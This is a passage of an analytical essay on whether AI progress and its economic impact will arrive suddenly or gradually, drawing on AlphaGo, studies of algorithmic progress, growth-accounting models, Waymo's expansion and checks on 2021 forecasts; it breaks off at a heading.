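DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is one of the best cases for testing these views. The strongest earlier programs played like good amateurs. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui five games to none, and it won all but one of 495 games against other programs. Five months later, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. The participants in the 2021 conversations disagreed over how many years ahead of the earlier trend AlphaGo was.

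AlphaGo combined methods that already existed, including tree search, deep networks and reinforcement learning. DeepMind also put far more money and hardware into computer Go than earlier projects had. The jump in playing strength would therefore look smaller plotted against computing power than against time. Christiano's model allows for jumps in small fields, so AlphaGo is only modest evidence about an industry as large as AI is now.

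AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and learned without any human games. It surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after about three days of training, and every earlier version after 40 days. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, because a fairly simple architecture had overtaken centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson answered that success at one game was weak evidence about minds that have to cope with many subjects. His answer looked stronger when the next broadly capable systems, the GPT models, depended on enormous amounts of human text.

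Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how quickly a system might pass through the human range. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player, to 4,000, somewhat above the best player's. The total computation used less than tripled over that period. But he warned that a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and that the final version was larger and trained for much longer. He estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation if developers adapted the system properly at each stage.

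How long this takes depends on how much hardware the developers start with. The computation used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company already using the largest available computers would need roughly two and a half to four years to increase its computation by a factor of 30 to 300. A group that started with one graphics card could rent 300 of them within days. Byrnes's claim about speed therefore depends heavily on his claim about hardware.

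Go is also one of the easiest subjects to practice, because a program can play millions of games at almost no cost and the rules decide who has won. Few kinds of paid work can be practiced so easily.

Other technologies give a rough idea of how common jumps are. In a 2020 survey of historical trends, the research group AI Impacts identified ten events that each brought more than a century's progress at the previous rate on at least one measure. They included the atomic bomb, for the energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. AI Impacts had searched for suspected jumps, so they are probably less common in ordinary trends.

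The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure, so even a jump of a century's progress on one measure may have little effect on the economy. Cotra argued that such surveys are relevant because they show how often someone finds one idea that greatly improves a technology many people are already trying to improve. The surveys are good evidence that jumps are uncommon, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a reachable core did exist.

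### How much progress came from a few ideas

Researchers can also ask whether the past decade of AI progress came from many small ideas or a few large ones. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the algorithms responsible.

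Researchers took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older ones. Most of the newer components each saved less than half of the computing power. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of language network, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

The team then compared transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

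A new design's advantage over an old one grows with computation when its error falls with a steeper exponent. Suppose the old design's excess error falls as C^−0.08, where C is the amount of computation, and the new design's falls as C^−0.10. If their errors are equal at C = 1, the old design needs C^1.25 to match what the new one achieves with C. The new design's advantage is therefore a factor of C^0.25, which is 10 when C is 10,000 and 100 when C is 100 million, even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

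By extending their measured curves to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at these estimates:

| Change | Reduction in computation | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| **Total** | **About 3,360 times** | **About 12** |

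Two ideas therefore account for about 88 per cent of the doublings. This counts against Hanson's picture of many small improvements, at least for training efficiency, but it only partly supports sudden discovery. Eight people, most of them at Google, published the transformer in 2017, and Byrnes would expect such an idea to come from a small group. The transformer was already a large improvement at the time, but companies needed years of rising investment to get most of its benefits, so its economic effects arrived gradually, as Christiano would expect.

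The numbers are uncertain because the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues used for the comparison had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so the 352 is a very long extrapolation. More careful tuning might also make LSTMs scale better. The team left improvements in data and reinforcement learning out of its total, and its estimate is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier 22,000.

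Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms comes from better training data. He relies on his experience rather than detailed evidence. If Millidge is right, Hanson's emphasis on content still applies, in a different form, because good data consists of very many separate pieces of knowledge.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that, apart from the transformer and the better balance between model size and data, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have cut the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. One of his checks is nanochat, a recent program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product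 of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data.

He thinks this supports a sudden arrival. If researchers usually get close to a method's limits quickly, they should do the same with a new method. He calls the comparison weak evidence and says he has no experience of training language models. The conclusion also depends on his view that a brain-like system would need little data or computing power. If it needed as much of either as language models do, developers would again have to spend years collecting data and building data centres.

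Other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives figures of 16× and 60× per year, depending on how the data are summarised, and an overall estimate of about 20×, with an 80 per cent range from 2× to 200×. These figures measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after some model has reached it. Distillation from better models may explain part of the fall. Fast catch-up is weak evidence about how soon someone will discover a new method, but it suggests that rivals could copy one quickly if they could use its output.

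Progress with present methods has not been perfectly smooth either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a recent acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of ability. Developers made these models by adding reinforcement learning to existing language models. A core could arrive the same way, through another stage of training that has a much larger effect than its developers expect.

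Byrnes doubts that reinforcement learning has changed models so deeply. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he suggests that even if reinforcement learning took half of the computing power, it might supply only about 0.01 per cent of the information that a model gains in training. One commenter replied that some information matters far more than the rest. A general method of reasoning might take very little information, just as a programmer can write a reinforcement learning script in 500 lines, while a model's knowledge of local pastries takes up space and hardly matters. This reply is strong for a general core, because a core is compact by definition and reinforcement learning would have to add only a small amount of information.

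Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an important idea may look modest, or even harmful, until somebody tries it with a lot of computing power. Such a core would favour the largest companies, because a small group could have the right idea and abandon it after a disappointing test. Byrnes instead imagines a core that works on little hardware.

### Companies looking for another method

Several well-known researchers have left large laboratories to look for a different approach. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 to build superintelligence and sell nothing before then. It raised $1 billion that year and a reported $2 billion the next. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that current models generalize dramatically worse than people. He had ideas about what was missing but would not discuss them in detail.

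Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He wants systems to learn a model of the physical world, largely from video, by predicting its important features rather than every pixel. In 2025, his former group at Meta published an early result with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen during training. That is impressive for so little robot data, but picking up objects is a long way from mastering any new job.

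François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to combine deep learning with *program synthesis*, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples. The approach follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has started Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience. Press reports in early 2026 said the company was seeking to raise about $1 billion.

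These companies fit neither picture of discovery well. They are small compared with OpenAI, and their founders think present methods lack something fundamental. But they have enough money to scale up a promising result within weeks, so a core might never go through a stage of running unnoticed on one graphics card. They also weaken the argument that someone would have found a core already, because most of the money for alternatives has arrived since 2024, and far more has gone into language models.

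Secrecy could make a discovery more sudden for outsiders. Christiano's two curves are useful only if outsiders can see both. They cannot plot either curve for a company that has no products and does not publish its methods, although its investors and staff may know more.

### Research done by AI systems

AI systems could also find a core themselves. Companies already use them for much of their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, by its R&D Automation Index, its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the index.

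OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

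Doing a quarter of the work does not by itself make research much faster. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, a project would finish at most 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger if researchers used the saved effort to try ideas that were previously too much trouble. But if experiments have to wait for chips, faster programming may make little difference.

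Finding a new idea is different from doing known work faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are not many, and newer models may do better, but these results suggest that engineering had become easier for AI than deciding what to try and judging whether it had worked.

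AI's successes in mathematics are evidence that it can contribute new ideas. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes argues that these ideas have so far been fairly small additions to what people know. When a model solves an open problem, experts with the right background can usually follow the solution quickly, using concepts they already have. Modern number theory, by contrast, takes students years to understand because it rests on two centuries of new concepts. Byrnes thinks AlphaZero developed a comparable body of concepts for Go and chess, whereas language models start from existing human knowledge and adjust it slightly.

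However, a core might need only a small addition. The transformer had an enormous effect by making new use of *attention*, a technique researchers had already been using for several years. An AI system that was good at recombining known ideas and testing thousands of combinations could find something similar without creating a new branch of science.

A program has already discovered a learning rule in a more limited setting. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind, including Silver, had many simulated agents learn in a variety of environments while a second process adjusted their learning rule. The resulting rule did better than the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well in environments not used in the search. The researchers still chose the general form of the rule and the measure of success. Their method also needed problems on which a computer can run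 and score a very large number of attempts.

Searching for a general core this way would be much harder. Each candidate might have to learn several difficult subjects before anyone could tell whether it was general, and the scoring would have to distinguish a core from wide coverage. If Byrnes is right that a core needs little computing power, a large company could test thousands of candidates at once. But if a core can be detected only in the largest training runs, AIs doing the research would have to wait for computers, as human researchers do.

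Improvements in AI could also speed up further improvements. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of their efficiency lets them do twice as much research per month. Progress then speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. For example, a doubling that takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one is finished in three quarters of the time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the large role of ideas like the transformer could count either for or against such an explosion, depending on the rest of the model. It could count against one because much of the past gain came from using the same algorithm on bigger computers, and better software alone would not provide those computers.

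Byrnes does not expect language models to find the core by themselves. He compares them to search engines and programming tools, which help researchers without replacing them. He made that prediction in 2025. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI make the comparison harder to defend, though neither company claims its systems can choose a research direction as well as its best people. Byrnes adds that being wrong would not matter much to him, because the new kind of AI would be just as dangerous whoever discovered it.

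A system that could find a general core without human help could probably also do a lot of valuable work in software and engineering. Its developer could sell that work, so economic effects would tend to come before the discovery. But a company might keep its best system for its own research instead. If that system found a core within a few months, most of the economy would have had little time to use the system first.

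## How narrow systems affect the economy, and how far they have

A system that can do a task adds nothing to output until someone uses it. The gain then depends on the task's share of the total cost and on how much of the remaining work people still have to do.

### From one task to a whole economy

Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year on handling claims, including $3 million on reading and sorting documents. A new model can do the reading. The insurer spends $1 million on adaptation work, which means connecting the model to its records, testing it on old claims and changing what its staff do. Reading then costs $0.6 million a year, so the whole process costs $7.6 million, and the project pays for itself in five months.

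Further improvements to the model are worth much less. If the reading became free, the insurer would save only another $0.6 million, because people would still have to inspect damaged roofs and negotiate with builders. The insurer would still need about twice as many inspectors to handle twice as many claims.

An insurer a tenth of the size would save $240,000 a year, so the same $1 million project would take more than four years to pay off. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites a finding that investment in AI raised growth mainly at larger firms, and the slower payoff at small firms may help explain it. If Byrnes is right about a general core, it would learn each insurer's procedures by itself, so the small firm could use it as easily as the large one.

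### Hulten's rule

The economist Charles Hulten worked out how savings on particular tasks add up across an economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of his rule to AI:

productivity gain = share of costs affected × average saving on those costs.

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The insurer saved 80 per cent on 30 per cent of its costs, so its gain is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent.

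For the United States, Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years. About a fifth of tasks seemed suitable for AI, but he expected less than a quarter of these to be worth automating for firms. With an average saving of about 14.4 per cent, the gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. He thought even this could be too high, since firms would automate the easy tasks first.

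The rule is simple, so most of the disagreement is about the inputs. Using different inputs, Aghion and Bunel (2024) got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, put newer experimental results into Acemoglu's framework and got a gain of about 20 per cent over a decade, or 1.8 per cent a year.

In Merali's experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks of about 26 minutes, such as revising a financial report, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Access to a model raised their basic earnings per minute by 81 per cent, and graders gave their work 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.3 without one. Each additional year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8 per cent. Merali's estimate is higher than Acemoglu's largely because Merali assumed that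 models would keep improving, whereas Acemoglu took their abilities as fixed.

Two of Merali's other results suggest that the 20 per cent is optimistic. On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, the total gain was only $0.34 a minute, which could have been due to chance, compared with $1.58 on purely analytical tasks. Newer models wrote better reports on their own, but people who used them did not hand in better work, perhaps because they stopped once a report seemed good enough. However, the participants had only a chat window, and newer systems can operate the tools themselves.

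The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that the calculation leaves out the most important channels, especially research. If more fields could use large amounts of computing power to make discoveries, productivity growth might double. The objection seems right about the formula, which counts only savings on existing tasks. But research has bottlenecks too. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting, even though a computer can invert it extremely fast.

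### Weak links

Hulten's rule works best for small savings. If AI makes some tasks almost free, the gain depends on how far an abundance of those tasks can make up for a shortage of others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that it cannot do so very well. They call tasks "weak links", because too little of any one of them holds back the whole. (A well-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed.)

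Suppose a builder's output depends on design and construction as follows:

output = 1 ÷ (1/design + 1/construction).

If the builder has 2 units of each, output is 1. Ten times as much design raises output to 1 ÷ (1/20 + 1/2), or 1.82. Even unlimited design would raise it only to 2.

More generally, suppose AI makes a group of tasks unlimited, and those tasks used to account for a share s of total costs. If nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

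(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Here σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. When σ is one or more, unlimited amounts of a single task would make output unlimited. In the builder's case, s and σ are both one half, so output doubles.

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
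|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, one third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. At that value, unlimited free software would raise American output by less than 1 per cent, and unlimited cognitive work would raise it by about a fifth.

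These figures may be too low because they are based on the remaining workers and machines staying where they are. If everyone who did cognitive work moved to the other two thirds of the economy and was just as productive there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), and output would rise by 78 per cent instead of 19. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the lower figure is probably more accurate for the first few years. Some of the additional gain should appear as people retrain.

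In the same model, automation is very important over long periods. When a firm first replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost about the same, so the firm gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no tasks after 1950.

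This estimate depends on how many tasks firms automated, which the two economists measured by asking ChatGPT's research tool. They call this measurement "heroic". When they halved the estimated rate of automation, the machines' minimum advantage fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so the historical result is far from secure.

The history of computers supports the idea of weak links more directly. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist quotes Jones as saying that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Some readers think Jones overestimates how long bottlenecks will last. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than in any of Jones's scenarios.

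If weak links matter this much, narrow systems could take over many tasks and still leave total output close to its earlier path. A core should have a larger effect because it could also take over the tasks that narrow systems leave behind. But a core limited to cognitive work would at first face the same shortage of builders and nurses. It would have to design robots, or find some other way around it, before output could grow without limit.

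### Systems that are almost complete

Yudkowsky had already used similar reasoning in 2021, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He described world output as the sum of many small things, with so many bottlenecks between them that a leap in one part hardly moves the total. He also thought some technologies are worth very little until they are complete. For example, someone with 95 per cent of the technology for a self-replicating artificial bacterium would not get even 10 per cent of its impact.

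His main example was a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of road situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". If a trip involves 100 separate situations, such a car completes about 37 per cent of its trips without help. At 99.9 per cent, it completes about 90 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent about 99 per cent. But a taxi company saves the driver's wages only when the car can run without a driver. So even if the technology improves steadily, the improvement to 99.9 per cent may earn the company nothing, while the improvement to 99.99 per cent may earn it a great deal.

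He also expected governments to keep AI out of large parts of the economy. Even if strange half-genius systems existed for a few months or years before AGI, "they will still not be allowed to build houses". He contrasted our world with an imagined one that had open borders and no legal limits on the supply of homes and medical care. That world would already be building new cities, with fences to keep other traffic away from its 99-per-cent cars, and might well double its output before AGI arrived.

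His remaining reason, that firms would take the easy profits and stop there, is the least convincing. A firm that stops may lose customers to a competitor that goes further, and it takes only a few ambitious firms to change an industry. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he admitted that he found it hard to understand why so many chief executives were content with so little, but said that they seemed to be.

### Filling the gaps

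Ngo's reply, that people do whatever the machines cannot, works well when a person can correct the machine with little effort. A translator who has to fix one sentence in a hundred saves most of the work. But the reply works badly when someone has to be present all the time in case something goes wrong, as a safety driver does. The value of an incomplete system therefore depends both on how often it succeeds and on whether it can detect a problem and wait safely for help.

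Cotra thought regulation would matter less than Yudkowsky expected, because large gains could come from lightly regulated industries that have little contact with the public, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing and shipping. Google was already using machine learning to share work among its AI chips, and programmers were starting to use Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Yudkowsky answered that sharing work among chips would soon reach its limit, but a much better Codex could be useful in many more places. He doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, though he thought he might well be wrong. The weak-link estimate for software supports his doubt.

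Christiano did not see why Yudkowsky kept returning to houses and health care. He said anyone would expect these to grow slowly at first and have little effect on other industries. He was more interested in whether the industries that make chips, data centres and solar panels would grow explosively. That could happen while most people's homes and hospitals stayed much the same.

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that no single system has to be complete, because specialised services, some of which would help create new ones, could together eventually do nearly everything a general agent could. AI laboratories have bought reinforcement learning environments for office work, which fits this picture fairly well.

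The services would have to cover nearly every task to raise output dramatically. When σ is 0.3, making 95 per cent of tasks unlimited raises output only 3.6 times, because the remaining 5 per cent hold it back. Those tasks may also be the most expensive to automate, since each could require its own data and adaptation work for a small market. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger if AI can also do the adaptation.

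### Driverless cars as a test

Driverless cars are a good test of these arguments. They are narrow systems, they work in a regulated industry that serves the public directly, and Yudkowsky chose them as his example. In 2005, five vehicles finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. More than twenty years later, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs a real business with them:

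| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Driverless miles to the end of June 2026 | 271.3 million |
| Miles added per quarter | About 50 million |
| Paid rides per week, May 2024 | About 50,000 |
| Paid rides per week, 2026 | More than 500,000 |
| Driverless rides in California, September 2026 | 1,528,823 |
| Markets served, December 2026 | 15 |

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports the mileage from Waymo's own data, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gives the weekly rides and markets. Waymo also says its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The figures for California rides are more independent, because companies have to report them to the state's regulator.

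Yudkowsky was right that cars of this kind would earn little for a long time. But regulators eventually let them onto public roads, and nobody had to build a new city. Waymo limits its service to areas it has mapped and tested, which serves part of the purpose of the fences he imagined, and it can expand those areas. In October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

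Having to adapt to each new city still slows Waymo's expansion. The company plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. In a new city, human drivers first map the streets, and then Waymo tests its cars with specialists on board. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix, by contrast, can drive in Madrid on the day they arrive.

The economic effect is also still tiny. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's 200 million are about one mile in 16,000. At an assumed $20 per ride, 500,000 rides a week bring in about $520 million a year, less than 0.002 per cent of American output. Removing the driver also leaves the other costs in place. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in the state.

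The evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim about delay more than his claim about refusal. It also shows that a narrow system can stop needing a driver without anybody discovering a general algorithmic core. Once the cars could drive without one, the number of rides grew about tenfold in two years. Software should spread faster, since a company can copy a program without buying a car, but many office tasks also have expensive errors and local rules.

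### How quickly firms can absorb AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect delays of this kind throughout the economy. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI will take decades, as those of electricity did. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The larger gains came when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors.

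In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations. This takes time, and people may not want to be part of the experiment. He thinks the consequences of errors explain much of where AI agents work well. A research tool that writes a poor report wastes a few minutes, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing wastes money.

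Narayanan also doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed ability, because success depends on having an advantage over competitors, and an AI that everyone has gives nobody an advantage. This is a problem for Byrnes's test, which is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in revenue. The first such AI might pass, and a better one might still fail a year later because its rivals used similar systems. Cotra accepts the point about competition, but replies that people could still end up as chief executives on paper who have to follow their AI's advice on everything.

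She disagrees more strongly about the order of events. AI may take a very long time to reach the last doctor or lawyer, but she wants to know where the first explosive effects will occur. If companies use AI almost entirely to improve AI, most of its effects on everyone else could come late and suddenly. Narayanan said he would change his mind substantially if records from inside the companies showed AI systems leading teams and making large purchases. He would also see it as evidence against his view if training on games carried over to open-ended work. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is not yet evidence of that, because they are still games.

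Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett took the opposite side from Cotra in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued that formal research explains only a modest part of economic growth, and that fully automating it takes much the same range of skills as many other jobs, so AI should already be doing a lot of ordinary work by the time it can do all research. This is a strong argument that AI will visibly affect the economy before an explosion in research. It is weaker against Byrnes, because a small group that discovered a core would not have to build the intermediate systems first.

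In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They did not think that protecting a few areas of human work would prevent a huge temporary rise in output. But they considered explosive growth this century only about as likely as not if AGI arrives, because the prediction applies the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

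### What would count as a large effect

People who say that AI will "transform the economy" may mean very different amounts of change. The four thresholds below cover most of the range, and their sizes assume world output of about $120 trillion a year.

| Threshold | What would count | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Sales of AI products reach 1% of world output | $1.2 trillion a year |
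| Visible productivity growth | American output per hour grows 3% a year for several years | About twice the rate of 1973–1995 |
| Share of the economy | Hardware and software reach 10–20% of world output | $12–24 trillion a year |
| Christiano's doubling | World output doubles within four years | Growth of 19% a year |

The 1 per cent line is arbitrary, but reaching it would make AI one of the world's larger industries. The productivity threshold has a precedent in the period from 1995 to 2004, when American firms were adopting computers and the internet and output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year. Merali's 20 per cent would be easy to see, but Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent over a decade would be far too small to notice, because productivity figures often move by more than that from one year to the next.

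Christiano's threshold is much harder for narrow systems to reach. In Jones and Tonetti's static calculation with σ at 0.3, AI would have to make output unlimited in about 80 per cent of the economy to double total output. If workers and machines could move freely to the remaining tasks, 38 per cent would be enough. Either share extends well beyond software, and the doubling would also have to happen within four years.

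### Revenue and investment

The revenue of the leading laboratories has grown very fast. OpenAI's annual run rate was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put it near $70 billion in late September 2026. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Both 2026 figures come from unnamed sources, so they are less reliable than audited accounts. A run rate also scales recent revenue up to a full year, so neither company had earned this much in twelve months.

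Together, the two run rates come to about $135 billion, or 0.11 per cent of world output, which is about a ninth of the revenue threshold. The total leaves out AI sales by Google, Microsoft and others, so the whole industry is closer to it.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of value. If a firm pays $200 for a model that saves it $2,000 worth of work, revenue understates the benefit. A firm that pays for subscriptions its staff never open gets no benefit, but the sale still counts as revenue. Some of the money may also replace spending on older software or contractors, in which case it doesn't represent new output.

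Investment is several times larger. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The $725 billion is about 0.6 per cent of world output, although it includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

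This spending shows what the companies expect, but it is not evidence that AI has already produced that much value. A new data centre adds to output while builders are working on it, even if nobody ever uses it. The spending adds less to American output than the total suggests, because the companies also build abroad and import many of their chips. If the investment fails to pay off, this boost to output could reverse within a few years.

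Even including investment, the share of the economy that Christiano described is a long way off. Jones shows that income from computers has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 per cent of American output since the 1980s. Computers spread everywhere, but their prices fell so quickly that spending on them hardly grew as a share of output. Useful AI systems could likewise become so cheap that they never account for 10 per cent of output, even while people use them for nearly everything. Revenue and spending would then understate how much narrow systems had changed the economy.

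### Use, productivity and jobs

The number of firms that use AI is rising steadily. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share in the US Census Bureau's survey grew from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. A firm can count as a user even if only a few employees use AI occasionally, so the share is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

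In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and the figures come from executives' answers rather than measurements, but neither fact would obviously bias the results towards so little change in profits. Firms may be paying for adaptation work now and expecting the savings later. They may also have passed the savings on to customers in lower prices.

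Measurements of individual tasks often show large productivity gains. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* reviews experiments in writing, consulting and customer support, in which less experienced workers usually gained the most. But AI could make people worse at tasks beyond its abilities. It is also unclear how much of the time saved goes into producing something customers want.

Software development is probably the best place to check whether AI raises output, since programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but the number of software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. One would expect this if writing code were no longer the main limit, since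 somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. Counting downloads could miss improvements in quality or software that a firm keeps for itself, so the benefit may be larger than it looks.

The effect on employment is also uneven. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. Young workers may suffer first because employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, and because beginners often do the well-defined tasks that AI does best. Weaker hiring for other reasons, especially in technology companies, could explain part of the gap.

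A job can survive long after AI learns its best-known task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to doctors and patients and decide which scans to order, and these tasks become more valuable when reading a scan gets cheaper. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a driverless car takes over the whole job.

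## The predictions of 2021 and what happened

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano spent hours looking for something to bet on and found very little. Each thought the present world looked the way his view implied, so both expected to forecast the near term from ordinary trends. They and Ngo still made some statements that anyone can now check, at least in part.

| Who | Statement | Conditions | By October 2026 |
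|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Mathematics is like Go, so AI can do it shallowly | Needs new techniques; no date | AI produces new mathematics; how deep it is remains disputed |
| Yudkowsky | GPT-5 will "largely" not write correct science papers | GPT-3's architecture with more layers and training | GPT-5 did not meet the condition |
| Yudkowsky | Extending GPT-3 directly may not match a person | 300 trillion parameters, 10 trillion samples | Nobody has published such a run |
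| Yudkowsky | AGI needs at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four | No date | Open |
| Christiano | Larger models and known techniques bring continuous gains, but not human level | Five years | Large gains, past human level in places |
| Christiano | One clever idea worth four times the computing power would be very surprising | "In a few years", in a crowded field | Reasoning training probably exceeded this |
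| Both | AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | By 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Both | A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis | Before fast economic growth, or before the end of the world | Open |

### The Olympiad bet

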